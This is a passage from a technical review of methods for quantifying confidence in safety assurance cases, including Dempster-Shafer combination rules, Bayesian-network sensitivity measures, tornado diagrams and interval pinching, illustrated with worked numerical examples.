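| Alternative | Another independent argument still supports the whole claim |
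| Complementary | Support for the claim falls but does not vanish |
| Necessary and sufficient conditions | The claim is false |
| Sufficient conditions only | Nothing follows about the claim |

For a complementary argument, belief in the conclusion is the weighted average of belief in the premises, multiplied by belief in the warrant. Disbelief follows the same pattern. For necessary and sufficient conditions, the formulas are

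belief = belief in warrant × product of the premises' beliefs

disbelief = belief in warrant × (1 − product of the premises' plausibilities).

Suppose the warrant is certain, one premise has a belief of 0.8 and no disbelief, and the other has a disbelief of 0.8 and no belief. With equal weights, the complementary formula gives 0.4 for both belief and disbelief. The formula for necessary and sufficient conditions gives zero belief and a disbelief of 0.8. The expert's choice of type can thus matter more than any of the ratings.

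Ayoub and colleagues use only Dempster's rule and the weighted average, and choose between them based on how much of the conclusion each premise covers. In their example, developers use formal verification and testing to support a claim that a system satisfies ten safety requirements. The table below shows their rules applied to the two sources from the earlier example, with formal verification as source 1 and testing as source 2. In the third and fourth rows, the requirements covered by both methods form a separate part of the claim. Dempster's rule combines the evidence for that part, and all the parts are then averaged.

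| Requirements covered | Belief | Disbelief | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both methods cover all ten ("alternative") | 0.901 | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Verification 1 to 3, testing 4 to 10 ("disjoint") | 0.660 | 0.155 | 0.185 |
| Verification 1 to 4, testing 4 to 10 ("overlap") | 0.690 | 0.141 | 0.169 |
| Verification 1 to 4, testing 1 to 10 ("containment") | 0.720 | 0.145 | 0.135 |
| Verification 1 to 3, testing 4 to 8, nothing for 9 and 10 | 0.540 | 0.115 | 0.345 |

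The last row shows how they treat missing support. Unless the reviewer knows otherwise, they assign all the weight of an uncovered part to "unknown", which lowers both belief and disbelief.

Ayoub and colleagues' worked example is mostly about gaps in an argument. The argument lists three hazards. Formal verification gives a belief of 0.80 that the developers have dealt with the first. Dempster's rule combines two analyses of the second into a belief of 0.815, which falls to 0.652 because a justification behind them covers only 80% of cases. The average for the two hazards is 0.726. Nothing addresses the third hazard, so the reviewer multiplies by 2/3 and gets 0.484. The reviewer then multiplies by 0.7 because the argument ignores hazards that accumulate, and halves the result because the reviewer thinks the list omits three hazards. This leaves 0.169 for belief, 0.022 for disbelief and 0.809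 unknown. Ayoub and colleagues expect an expert to reject this argument. Someone given only a probability of 0.169 might think the system is dangerous, but someone given all three masses can see that the developers have hardly begun to argue that it is safe.

In Ayoub and colleagues' figures, the incomplete hazard list lowers the final belief more than the third hazard does, although their advice to the developers puts the third hazard first. Removing the discount for the incomplete list would double the final belief, while treating the third hazard to the same standard as the other two would raise it by half.

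Averaging is a poor choice when the claim needs every premise, as it does here. In the disjoint row of the table, suppose a test shows conclusively that the system violates requirement 10. The claim that the system satisfies all ten is then false, but averaging lowers the belief in it only from 0.66 to 0.60. Ayoub and colleagues left out Cyra and Górski's stricter types because they thought no single premise in a safety case should be able to defeat the whole argument. If one could, they said, a reviewer should simply check that premise, without any calculation. That may work when a premise is conclusively refuted, but it doesn't help when the system probably violates a requirement.

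All these rules require someone to choose a suitable formula for each type of step. Wang, Guiochet and colleagues (2019), in *Safety Case Confidence Propagation Based on Dempster-Shafer theory*, instead used Dempster's rule to derive formulas for steps with one, two or any number of premises. LAAS's *Safety arguments and confidence quantification* explains that the expert's assessments are converted into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, and that the formulas distinguish complementary premises from redundant ones.

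Idmessaoud, Dubois and Guiochet (2024), in *Confidence assessment in safety argument structure*, write the connection between premises and conclusion as logical statements and put masses on those statements. In the simplest case, there are two: "if the premise is true, the conclusion is true" and "if the premise is false, the conclusion is false". Suppose that the expert gives them masses of p and r and leaves the rest unknown. Dempster's rule then gives

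belief in conclusion = p × belief in premise

disbelief in conclusion = r × disbelief in premise.

The two numbers can be very different. If the premise is that a proof of the code's correctness exists, p may be close to 1 and r close to 0, because correct programs often have no proof.

When the conclusion needs several independent premises and the logical statements are certain, the same method gives

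belief = product of the premises' beliefs

disbelief = 1 − product of (1 − disbelief) over the premises.

The distinction between disbelief and uncertainty matters to the dispute over whether to multiply confidence through an argument. With twenty hazards, and a belief of 0.97 that the developers have dealt with each one, belief in the conclusion is only 0.54. If the remaining 0.03 for each hazard is uncertainty, disbelief in the conclusion is zero and plausibility is 1. If 0.01 of it is disbelief, disbelief in the conclusion rises to 0.18. Multiplying single probabilities gives 0.54 in both cases. Dempster-Shafer theory still gives low belief for large arguments, but it shows whether the cause is limited support or evidence of danger.

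The expert has to supply more numbers in return. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) reports that Idmessaoud and colleagues' method needs a decision and a confidence rating, each on a five-point scale, for every item of evidence. For every step, the expert chooses how the premises combine, then rates the effect of each premise, and of the premises together, when true and when false. A step with n premises needs 2n + 3 choices. The output is a decision and a level of confidence for the top claim.

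For an argument of about 350 nodes, Diemert and Weber count as many as 1,716 choices for the Dempster-Shafer method, compared with 971 for Hobbs and Lloyd's Bayesian method. With sensible defaults, they estimate that the Dempster-Shafer method takes 26 hours of work and the Bayesian method 14. These times are assumptions rather than measurements, and about 11 of the 12 extra hours come from allowing five minutes for each of the two ratings of an item of evidence. An expert who has just read a test report to give the first rating may need only seconds for the second.

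Turning ratings into numbers raises a further problem. "Tolerable" lies between "opposable" and "acceptable", but the expert hasn't said that it lies exactly halfway. *A qualitative counterpart of belief functions with application to uncertainty propagation* calls such numbers "often a naive encoding of qualitative expert inputs". As an alternative, Idmessaoud and colleagues offer versions of their rules and expert questions based on the theory of qualitative capacities. The expert supplies levels on an ordered scale, and the result is also a level.

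A qualitative, ordered scale avoids invented precision, but it cannot show doubts or supports accumulating. The analyst can take the lower or higher of two levels but cannot multiply them. If a claim needs twenty premises and each has "high" support, taking the lowest level leaves the claim at "high", whereas multiplication would give it less support. Two moderately good sources also cannot add up to a strong one if the analyst may only take the higher of their levels.

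### Setting disbelief to zero

An earlier scheme from the Toulouse group made the opposite trade-off, dropping one of the three masses to simplify the calculation. In *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015), Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche assume that the leaves of a safety case cannot be false, and set disbelief to zero throughout. A single number, the confidence g, then describes each node, with 1 − g as its uncertainty, so ordinary Bayesian-network software can do the arithmetic.

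The simplification works neatly for alternative arguments. Without disbelief there is no conflict, so K is zero and Dempster's rule becomes

g = 1 − (1 − g1) × (1 − g2),

which is a noisy-OR without a leak in which each parent suffices. Guiochet and colleagues multiply g1 and g2 by factors for the strength of each inference, just as in the noisy-OR formula for independent parents. With a single premise, confidence in the conclusion is the premise's confidence times such a factor.

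Their rule for complementary arguments is less convincing. It is a modified noisy-AND in which two premises have weights p and q. When both premises have full confidence, the conclusion gets the average, v = (p + q) / 2. If only the premise with weight p has full confidence, the conclusion gets v × (1 − q), and if neither does, it gets zero. A premise with a weight of 0.1 should hardly matter, but adding one with full support to a fully supported premise with a weight of 1 lowers confidence in the conclusion from 1 to 0.55. This happens because the weight has to express two different things, the importance of the premise and the strength of the inference. The flaw could matter in practice, because all but two of the arguments in their 65-node network for a rehabilitation robot were complementary.

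Setting disbelief to zero prevents the model from representing counter-evidence. Suppose that source 1 again gives 0.80 to true, 0.05 to false and 0.15 to unknown, and that a new source gives 0.10, 0.80 and 0.10.

| Calculation | Belief | Disbelief | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source 1 alone | 0.800 | 0.050 | 0.150 |
| Both sources, Dempster's rule | 0.493 | 0.465 | 0.042 |
| Both sources, disbelief counted as unknown | 0.820 | 0 | 0.180 |

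Full Dempster-Shafer theory lowers belief from 0.80 to 0.49 when a new source provides 0.10 of support and 0.80 of opposition. The simplified model raises confidence to 0.82 because it counts the support but treats the opposition as ignorance.

Guiochet and colleagues' assumption is easier to defend for a finished case, since developers should investigate an unfavourable result and repair the system or the claim before submitting the argument. They ranked the inputs in a tornado graph to find weak points in the support. An assessor looking for defeaters also needs to enter results that count against a claim, which the simplified model cannot represent. Wang's later work at LAAS restored disbelief as a separate quantity.

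## How sensitivity analysis ranks the nodes of a Bayesian network

In a Bayesian network, an analyst can use sensitivity analysis to answer three different questions:

- How would confidence change if a particular statement turned out to be true or false?
- How would it change if one of the numbers in the tables were wrong?
- Which further evidence would reduce the remaining doubt most?

Different sensitivity questions need different measures, and a node that ranks first on one measure may not rank first on another. *Bayesian Networks for Probabilistic Inference and Decision Analysis in Forensic Science*, a textbook, uses "sensitivity analysis" as a broad term for several related activities, including sensitivity to findings, which is how strongly an item of information supports one hypothesis against another. A published ranking is hard to interpret unless the analyst says which question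 it answers.

The main example below is Bloomfield and Rushby's testing network, with its printed tables. In this network, a passed test gives 99.79% confidence in the top claim, that the system is correct.

### Fixing a node at true or false

The analyst answers the question about statements by fixing a node at "true", recalculating confidence in the top claim, and then doing the same with "false". The table shows the results for the testing network after a passed test.

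| Node | Confidence if true | Confidence if false | Probability that it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification correct | 99.94% | 63.0% | 0.41% |
| Oracle correct | 99.95% | 90.3% | 1.65% |
| Testability high | 99.91% | 97.2% | 4.62% |

The joint probabilities calculated earlier for a pass with a bad oracle were 1.448% for a correct system and 0.155% for an incorrect one, so the oracle's figure is 1.448 / (1.448 + 0.155) = 90.3%. Doubt about the system rises 46-fold, from 0.21% to 9.7%.

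In Bloomfield and Rushby's first version of the argument, the oracle's correctness is an assumption with no supporting evidence. Ranking only the evidence would omit this assumption, although it matters a great deal to the conclusion. The analysis should therefore include assumptions and side-claims as well as the leaves supported by documents.

Fixing a node in a Bayesian network means learning its state, which also changes what the assessor should believe about its causes. If the oracle is bad, the probability that the specification it came from is wrong rises from 0.41% to 24.7%. Most of the fall in confidence to 90.3% comes from this greater doubt about the specification. If the oracle had gone bad for an unrelated reason, such as a corrupted file, confidence would fall only to 99.1%. The analyst calculates that figure by removing the arrows into the oracle node before fixing it. The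 two calculations give the same result for a node without parents.

The difference matters to anyone acting on the ranking, because developers who found and replaced a bad oracle without going back to the specification might leave the more serious fault in place.

Evidence already in the network can be removed or reversed. If the manufacturer loses the test records, the analyst removes the result and confidence returns to 98.5%, a drop of about one point. If the system turns out to have failed the test, the analyst reverses the result and confidence falls to 53.0%, a drop of nearly 47 points. Analysts who report how much a piece of evidence matters should therefore state which change they made.

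### The equivalent measures in reliability engineering

Reliability engineers have long ranked the parts of a system by similar calculations. Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983), in *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, defined such measures for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), to evaluate how much a reactor's containment and safety functions matter. The measures carry over to an assurance case if doubt in the top claim takes the place of the probability that the system fails. Let D be the present doubt, D(true) the doubt if the node is true and D(false) the doubt if it is false. Then

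Birnbaum measure = D(false) − D(true)

risk achievement worth = D(false) / D

risk reduction worth = D / D(true).

The Fussell-Vesely measure is the probability that a component contributed to a failure, given that the system has failed. Its nearest equivalent for a Bayesian network is the probability that a node is false, given that the top claim is false, although a node can be false without contributing to the error in the top claim.

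| Node | Birnbaum | Risk achievement worth | Risk reduction worth | Fussell-Vesely equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification correct | 0.369 | 176 | 3.7 | 73% |
| Oracle correct | 0.096 | 46 | 4.1 | 76% |
| Testability high | 0.027 | 13 | 2.5 | 61% |

The specification comes first on the Birnbaum measure and on risk achievement worth, and the oracle comes first on the other two. A wrong specification would do more damage, but a bad oracle is four times as probable, so it accounts for slightly more of the doubt that remains. (The last column adds up to more than 100% because several nodes can be false at once.)

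Neither order is correct in general. DSI, a commercial vendor, recommends risk achievement worth for finding elements that must be kept from failing, and risk reduction worth for finding parts of a design that are worth improving. PTC's *Reliability Importance Analysis* advises using the Birnbaum measure when the same effort would reduce every component's unavailability by the same amount. That condition rarely holds in an assurance case, where one more review may halve the doubt about a document but leave the doubt about a tool unchanged.

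According to the NRC's *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments*, the Fussell-Vesely measure and risk achievement worth are the importance measures in common use, and the Birnbaum measure is used occasionally. Rausand warns in *System Reliability Theory* that the literature does not always define these measures consistently, so an analyst should give the formula as well as the name.

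### Changing one number in a table

The second question concerns errors in the inputs. Confidence in the top claim is a ratio of two probabilities, that of the claim and the evidence together and that of the evidence alone. If only one table entry x varies, and the other entries in its row adjust in proportion so that the row still adds up to 1, both probabilities are straight-line functions of x. Confidence therefore has the form

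f(x) = (ax + b) / (cx + d),

where a, b, c and d depend on the rest of the network. This is the sensitivity function. Its slope is

f′(x) = (ad − bc) / (cx + d)².

The sensitivity value is the absolute value of the slope at the current value of x. *Analysing Sensitivity Data from Probabilistic Networks* (van der Gaag and Renooij, 2013) attributes the measure to K. Blackmond Laskey. If no evidence has been entered, c is zero and the function is a straight line.

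Before any evidence is entered, the sensitivity value of a node without parents equals its Birnbaum measure. Before the test, the system is correct with probability 0.99 if the specification is correct and 0.50 if it is not. The difference is 0.49, so each extra percentage point of confidence in the specification adds 0.49 points of confidence in the system. After a passed test, the Birnbaum measure is 0.369 but the sensitivity value is only 0.153. The pass has already reduced doubt about the specification from 1% to 0.41%, so an error of one point in the original figure now changes that doubt by about 0.4 points.

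One of the less certain entries in the testing network is the probability that an incorrect system passes when the oracle is bad. The printed value is 0.30. With x in its place, confidence after a passed test is

f(x) = 0.97062 / (0.97111 + 0.00518x).

Varying x from 0 to 1 raises doubt nearly twelvefold, from 0.050% to 0.58%. This increase matters if the people deciding on deployment care about how likely the system is to be faulty. Yet the entry looks unimportant when judged by the fall in confidence, from 99.95% to 99.42%, or by the sensitivity value at 0.30, which is 0.0053.

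Chan and Darwiche (2014), in *When do Numbers Really Matter?*, explain why the first scale is misleading. They prove that for an entry x in the table of a yes/no node, and an output probability p,

size of slope ≤ p(1 − p) / (x(1 − x)).

When p is 0.998, the numerator of this fraction is about 0.002, so an input can have a large slope only if its own value is close to 0 or 1. Chan and Darwiche use this to explain why earlier studies found networks robust when their outputs were above 0.90. In an assurance case, it is a reason to distrust low sensitivity values, because any network that gives high confidence will tend to produce them, including one whose doubt could easily be ten times larger.

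They recommend measuring changes in odds, meaning the probability that a statement is true divided by the probability that it is false. In any network, changing an input's odds by some factor changes the output's odds by at most that factor. Raising the entry discussed above from 0.30 to 0.857, the value that reproduces Bloomfield and Rushby's published results, multiplies its odds by 14. The odds that the system is incorrect then rise by a factor of 2.4, well below the limit of 14.

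A small change in an input probability can move the output most in the opposite case, when the input is near 0 or 1 and the output is near 0.5. In Chan and Darwiche's example, people are reported to be leaving a building but there is no smoke, and a network gives a probability of 0.50 that somebody has tampered with the fire alarm. Raising the prior probability of tampering from 0.02 to 0.036 raises this to 0.65.

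The testing network has the same weakness after a failed test. Its tables give a correct system a 100% chance of passing if the oracle is correct. Lowering that entry to 99% raises confidence in a system that has failed the test from 53.0% to 65.1%, because a correct system can now fail even when the oracle is correct. The entry's sensitivity value is about 16 after a failed test, but 0.002 after a passed one. An analyst who checked the network only with the expected result, a pass, would not notice how much the confidence can depend on this entry.

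### Small slopes and decision thresholds

Van der Gaag and Renooij recommend examining any entry with a sensitivity value above 1 more closely, and *You Only Derive Once (YODO)* (2022) gives the same rule of thumb. After a passed test, no entry in the testing network has a sensitivity value that reaches 1, for the reason Chan and Darwiche give.

A low sensitivity value can also mislead because the curve bends. Van der Gaag and Renooij analysed a network for staging cancer of the oesophagus, with 42 variables and 932 probabilities. For one patient, an entry of 0.07 had a sensitivity value of 0.53, below the warning level. At 0.02 the value would have been 4.74, and at 0.20 only 0.07. The curve bends at 0.05, where its slope is exactly 1, and is steep below that point and almost flat above it. Van der Gaag and Renooij therefore advise checking every entry near the bend, as well as those with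 high sensitivity values.

Their alternative measure, the admissible deviation, fits assurance decisions better. In medicine the outcome of interest is often the most likely diagnosis, so they calculate how far an entry can move before that diagnosis changes. An assessor can likewise calculate how far an entry can move before confidence falls below the threshold for acceptance. Suppose that deployment requires 99.5% confidence that the system is correct. The table shows how far each of four entries from the testing network could move, on its own, before a system that has passed falls below that threshold.

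| Entry | Present value | Sensitivity value | Value at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification correct | 0.99 | 0.153 | 0.971 |
| System correct, if the specification is correct | 0.99 | 0.059 | 0.943 |
| Test passed, if the system is incorrect and the oracle correct | 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.34 |
| Test passed, if the system is incorrect and the oracle bad | 0.30 | 0.0053 | 0.85 |

An assessor can use the last column without knowing calculus, by asking whether the specification's reviewers could be wrong by two percentage points. Many reviewers would have to admit that they could. The last entry has the smallest slope and the largest margin, but it is the one in real dispute. The system is comfortably above the threshold at the printed 0.30 but just below it at 85.7%, so an apparent misprint would determine whether the system meets the threshold.

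Chan and Darwiche's program SamIam automates this kind of search. The user states a condition that the output should satisfy, and the program finds the smallest change to each entry that would achieve it on its own. In another version of the fire example, it found five such changes, and the user could dismiss three as implausible.

None of this takes much computing. Coupé, van der Gaag and Habbema (2000), in *Sensitivity analysis*, point out that finding the constants of a sensitivity function takes only three runs of the network, or two if the function is a straight line. For ALARM, a patient-monitoring network with 571 table entries, trying eleven values of every entry would take 6,281 runs. With a typical patient's data, only 54 entries could affect the result, so 162 runs were enough. *Integrating Probabilistic Trees and Causal Networks for Clinical and Epidemiological Data* (2025) used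 the same ratio and slope in the commercial program GeNIe.

When a noisy-OR formula generates a node's probability table, the analyst should vary the formula's parameters rather than individual rows, because each parameter affects several rows. *Sensitivity Analysis for Probability Assessments in Bayesian Networks* (2013) shows that a parent's noisy-OR parameter affects the child only when that parent is true.

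All these calculations change one input and hold the rest constant. Rohmer (2020), in *Uncertainties in conditional probability tables of discrete Bayesian Belief Networks*, therefore calls them local, and notes that varying many entries together in the same way soon becomes intractable. An alternative is to give every entry a probability distribution and calculate how much of the output's variance each one causes. *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (2024) develops such a method, starting from a disease network in which each of two probabilities has very little effect when varied alone. An entry with a small effect in a one-at-a-time analysis may still matter when other entries vary too.

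### Choosing the next piece of evidence

The third question is how much doubt a review or test will probably remove, which a team would like to know before commissioning it. The answer depends on how much each possible result would change confidence and how probable each result is.

One common measure is the first-order Sobol index. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), which applied it to a Bayesian network of survey answers, defines it as

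S = Var(E(Y | X)) / Var(Y).

Y is the statement of interest and X the node whose state the team might learn. The index is the share of Y's variance that learning X would remove on average. If both have only two states, the formula becomes

S = r(1 − r) × B² / (p(1 − p)),

where p is the present confidence in the top claim, r is the probability that the node is false and B is the Birnbaum measure. A node scores highly if its state would make a large difference and is also in real doubt. A node that everybody is sure about scores almost nothing, however disastrous it would be if they were wrong.

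For the testing network after a passed test, the index is 27% for the specification, 7% for the oracle and 1.5% for testability. A bad oracle is the more probable fault, but the specification ranks higher because its effect is larger and the formula squares the effect. A team that could remove all doubt about only one of the three should choose the specification.

These figures are averages, and a single result can increase uncertainty. The test's index was 40% before it was run. A pass, which had a probability of 97.3%, reduces the variance by 86%. A failure multiplies the variance by 17, since confidence falls from near certainty to almost one half. The failed test is still useful because it prevents the team from relying on unwarranted confidence.

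The index for a node also assumes that the team will learn the node's true state, which no review of a specification can guarantee. The team can make the calculation more realistic by adding a node for the review, with the probabilities that a good specification and a bad one would each pass, and finding the index for that node instead. Gattani uses a network in this way to find the smallest number of experiments that would give the required confidence.

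Mutual information is a similar measure that uses entropy instead of variance to measure uncertainty. *Trail-Weighted Influence Scores for Approximate Outcome Prediction in Bayesian Networks* (2026) compared several scores with the true relevance of each piece of evidence. On Asia, a small benchmark network, the rank correlation with true relevance was 0.73 for mutual information and 0.52 for the number of steps between nodes. Evidence close to the top claim is therefore not always the most relevant to it.

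More data may also reduce the uncertainty of an entry in a probability table rather than reveal the state of a node. *Variance Computation for Weighted Model Counting with Knowledge Compilation Approach* (2026) took a network with 43 uncertain entries, reduced the uncertainty of each in turn, and measured how far the variance of the output fell. It concluded that nobody can tell which entries matter most without doing the calculation.

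A reduction in uncertainty is worth paying for only if it could affect a decision. If deployment requires 95% confidence, a testability review could not change the decision, because confidence would still be 97.2% even if testability proved to be low. If deployment requires 99.5%, the review could change the decision, but testability's Sobol index would still be 1.5%, because the index does not depend on the threshold.

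### Tornado diagrams and the choice of range

The tornado diagram is the most familiar way to display a sensitivity analysis. The analyst moves each input from its lowest to its highest value while holding the others constant, then draws a bar for the resulting range of the output, with the longest bar at the top. *A Bayesian Network-Driven Zero Trust Model for Cyber Risk Quantification* (2026) uses this method to rank three financial barriers to better security in small businesses, with the cost of the technology first and poor budget estimates last.

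Guiochet and colleagues give a worked example for an assurance argument. Two independent supports, B and C, each give some confidence in claim A. The strengths of the links are p = 0.9 for B and q = 0.7 for C, and confidence is 0.8 in B and 0.7 in C. Their noisy-OR rule gives

g(A) = 1 − (1 − 0.9 × 0.8) × (1 − 0.7 × 0.7) = 1 − 0.28 × 0.51 = 0.857.

They then vary each input from 0 to 1. The results for B below are theirs, and the same formula gives the others.

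| Input | g(A) with input at 0 | g(A) with input at 1 | Length of bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in B | 0.490 | 0.949 | 0.459 |
| Strength of B's link, p | 0.490 | 0.898 | 0.408 |
| Confidence in C | 0.720 | 0.916 | 0.196 |
| Strength of C's link, q | 0.720 | 0.916 | 0.196 |

B has the longest bar, so Guiochet and colleagues identify it as the most influential input. The left end of each bar shows how much confidence the team could lose, and the right end shows how much it could gain. The strength of B's link has the second-longest bar but the smallest possible gain, because it is already 0.9. The team would gain more by improving either of the inputs for C.

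A range of 0 to 1 is also seldom realistic. Suppose B rests on a well-understood test, so confidence in it could reasonably lie between 0.75 and 0.85, and C rests on a new technique, with a reasonable range of 0.3 to 0.9.

| Input | Plausible range | Range of g(A) | Length of bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in B | 0.75 to 0.85 | 0.834 to 0.880 | 0.046 |
| Confidence in C | 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.779 to 0.896 | 0.118 |

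C now comes first by a wide margin, although the argument has not changed. The length of each bar is the node's slope multiplied by the width of its range. B's slope is more than twice C's (0.459 against 0.196), but C's range is six times as wide.

Coupé and colleagues found the same reversal in a small, fictitious medical network that predicts coma in cancer patients. Over the full range, the probability of raised serum calcium given metastatic cancer had four times as much effect as the probability of a brain tumour given metastatic cancer. Within the plausible intervals, 0.75 to 0.85 for the first and 0.05 to 0.5 for the second, the second probability had slightly more effect. They concluded that further work with the experts might be better spent on the brain tumour probability.

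Rankings in causal inference also depend on whether the analysis uses extreme or plausible cases. *Bayesian Sensitivity of Causal Inference Estimators under Evidence-Based Priors* (2026) reports simulations in which worst-case rankings were uncorrelated or negatively correlated with rankings that weighted each possibility by its plausibility.

Asking for ranges adds another judgement to the analysis. Coupé and colleagues admit that an expert who gives an interval quickly may not know whether it represents 90% or 100% certainty, and they advise making first intervals too wide rather than too narrow. Even rough ranges are better than the full range for deciding where to do more work, because using the full range means treating a measured failure rate and a guess as equally uncertain, which the team knows is false.

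Guiochet and colleagues state two limits of their method. A tornado diagram cannot identify combinations of changes, because it moves one input at a time. It also doesn't show which inputs are easiest to improve, so a team might do better to work on C even if B has the longer bar. Plausible ranges help only indirectly with the second limit. A wide range shows the team knows little about an input, but learning more could reveal that confidence should be lower.

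### Why a pure conjunction tells the analyst little

In many arguments the conclusion needs every premise. Besides the product rule described earlier, which multiplies the confidences c1 to cn in the premises, Bloomfield and Rushby formerly used a sum-of-doubts rule for such arguments:

doubt in conclusion ≤ (1 − c1) + (1 − c2) + … + (1 − cn), up to a maximum of 1.

This rule, unlike the product rule, holds even if the premises are correlated, because the probability that at least one is false cannot exceed the sum of their separate probabilities of being false.

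Under the product rule, a sensitivity analysis always ranks the least confident premise first, because the slope for premise i is the total confidence divided by that premise's confidence, ci. On a proportional scale the premises rank equally, because raising any ci by 1% of its value raises the total by 1%. Under the sum of doubts, all the slopes are equal, because reducing the doubt in any premise by one point reduces the doubt in the conclusion by one point.

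The example from Nešić and colleagues, in which the lower limit was 0.81, has seven uncertain premises. The table shows each rule's results for these premises.

| Confidence in premise | Slope, product rule | Gain if certain, product rule | Slope, sum of doubts | Gain if certain, sum of doubts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 (one premise) | 0.90 | 0.090 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 (one premise) | 0.86 | 0.043 | 1 | 0.05 |
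| 0.99 (each of five) | 0.82 | 0.008 | 1 | 0.01 |

Every column either ranks the premises in the order of the analyst's own estimates or ranks them all equally. Fixing any premise at "false" reduces confidence in the conclusion to zero under both rules, so risk achievement worth is the same for all of them.

Moving a premise from one branch to another, or grouping five premises under a new intermediate claim, also leaves the product and all its slopes unchanged. Bloomfield and Rushby's objection that such totals hardly depend on the argument therefore applies to the rankings too. An analyst can find the weakest premise in a pure conjunction just by sorting the inputs.

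The ranking has the opposite bias when two independent methods are pure alternatives, so that either can suffice alone. The slope for each method is then one minus the confidence in the other. With 95% confidence in testing and 90% in static analysis, the slopes are 0.10 for testing and 0.05 for static analysis. The stronger method therefore always ranks first, again regardless of the software.

The ranking is more informative when an argument combines the two forms. In the unreachable-code example, which needs the side-claim and one of the two methods, the slopes are 0.995 for the side-claim, 0.09 for testing and 0.045 for static analysis. The analyst has 90% confidence in both the side-claim and static analysis, yet an extra point of confidence in the side-claim raises confidence in the conclusion about 22 times as much as an extra point in static analysis. This difference comes from how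 the analyst has combined the three statements and can't be seen from the list of inputs alone, so a reviewer of the ranking should check that combination first.

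## How sensitivity analysis works on Dempster-Shafer models

In a Bayesian network, a yes/no node without parents has one free number, which the analyst can only raise or lower. A source in a Dempster-Shafer model has two free numbers, because its three masses must add up to 1, and the model's output is an interval from belief to plausibility. The analyst must therefore decide which mass to move, where to move it, and which end of the interval to watch. Guiochet and colleagues could draw a tornado diagram without making these choices only because they set disbelief to zero.

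Sensitivity analysis is also less established for Dempster-Shafer models than for Bayesian networks. Rohmer's review covers evidential networks, which propagate uncertainty using masses in place of exact probabilities, but the sensitivity methods it describes are specific to Bayesian networks.

### Moving mass within a source

Of the two sources combined earlier, source 1 had masses of 0.80 on "true", 0.05 on "false" and 0.15 on "unknown", and source 2 had 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20. Suppose a reviewer finds a fault in source 2 and moves 0.10 of its mass from "unknown" to "false". Belief in the claim falls from 0.901 to 0.890, and plausibility from 0.938 to 0.911. If the reviewer moves the same 0.10 to "true" instead, belief rises to 0.925. The table shows these and other changes, each made to a single source.

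| Change | Source 1 changed: belief | Source 1 changed: plausibility | Source 2 changed: belief | Source 2 changed: plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.901 | 0.938 | 0.901 | 0.938 |
| 0.10 from unknown to false | 0.893 | 0.907 | 0.890 | 0.911 |
| 0.10 from unknown to true | 0.949 | 0.962 | 0.925 | 0.944 |
| 0.10 from true to unknown | 0.855 | 0.916 | 0.877 | 0.933 |
| 0.10 from true to false | 0.844 | 0.883 | 0.864 | 0.905 |
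| All mass to unknown | 0.600 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.950 |

When 0.10 moves from "unknown" to "false", source 2 has more effect on belief and source 1 has more effect on plausibility, so the ranking of the two sources depends on which output the analyst watches. Belief is the natural choice for judging whether the case has enough support to be accepted. Plausibility is better for spotting danger, because it falls as disbelief rises.

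The last row removes source 2. Belief falls by ten points but plausibility rises slightly, because the source had supplied evidence against the claim as well as for it. An analyst who looked only at plausibility might conclude that losing the evidence had improved the case.

Dempster's rule can be rewritten to show where these effects come from. If t1 and t2 are the two sources' masses on "true", f1 and f2 their masses on "false", and K the conflict, then

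belief = 1 − (1 − t1) × (1 − t2) / (1 − K)

plausibility = (1 − f1) × (1 − f2) / (1 − K).

Moving mass from "unknown" to "false" doesn't change t1 or t2, so the product in the first formula stays at 0.08. Belief falls only because K rises from 0.19 to 0.27, which shrinks the divisor.

The size of the shift, 0.10, is arbitrary. If the masses came from expert ratings, moving a rating by one category makes more sense. For the earlier rating of "tolerable, with very high confidence" on Cyra and Górski's scales, lowering the confidence by one category moves 0.13 from "true" and 0.07 from "false" to "unknown". Lowering the decision by one category, to "opposable", moves 0.27 from "true" to "false". The expert's scales then determine which mass moves where. They also limit how fine a ranking can be, because a shift of 0.01 doesn't correspond to any change in the expert's rating.

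### Pinching an interval to a point

An analyst may also want to know how much of the output's width each input causes. Ferson and Tucker (2006), in *Sensitivity in Risk Analyses with Uncertain Numbers*, describe a method called pinching for calculations with uncertain quantities, and apply it to the reliability of a dike. The analyst replaces one uncertain input with a point, as if further study had settled it, and recalculates the output. With width as the measure of uncertainty, the result is

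reduction = 100 × (1 − width after pinching / width before pinching)%.

Suppose a conclusion needs two independent claims. Claim 1 has belief 0.80 and plausibility 0.95, and claim 2 has belief 0.60 and plausibility 0.80. The conclusion's belief is the product of the two beliefs, and its plausibility is the product of the two plausibilities, as in Idmessaoud and colleagues' rule for premises that are all needed.

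| Pinched input | Interval for the conclusion | Width | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.480 to 0.760 | 0.280 | |
| Claim 1, at 0.875 | 0.525 to 0.700 | 0.175 | 37.5% |
| Claim 2, at 0.70 | 0.560 to 0.665 | 0.105 | 62.5% |

A team that wants a narrower result should investigate claim 2 first. Few investigations would settle it completely, so the analyst can also pinch an input to a smaller interval. Pinching claim 2 to between 0.65 and 0.75 reduces the output's width by 31%, slightly less than settling claim 1 completely would.

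The midpoint is only one possible choice. Depending on the point, the reduction ranges from 32% to 43% for claim 1 and from 57% to 68% for claim 2, so claim 2 ranks first whichever point is chosen. In other models, the ranking can depend on the point. In one of Ferson and Tucker's examples, which adds two quantities without assuming anything about their dependence, the reduction from pinching one of them ranges from zero to 66%. They also warn that the percentages for different inputs need not add up to 100. For claims 1 and 2, the midpoint reductions do, but pinching each claim at its lower end gives 43% and 68%, which add up to 111%.

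Those lower ends also give the largest reductions. Pinching measures how much a finding would reduce ignorance, whether the finding is good or bad. If claim 2 turns out to deserve a confidence of only 0.60, the interval for the conclusion narrows to between 0.48 and 0.57, but the best confidence the team can hope for falls from 0.76 to 0.57.

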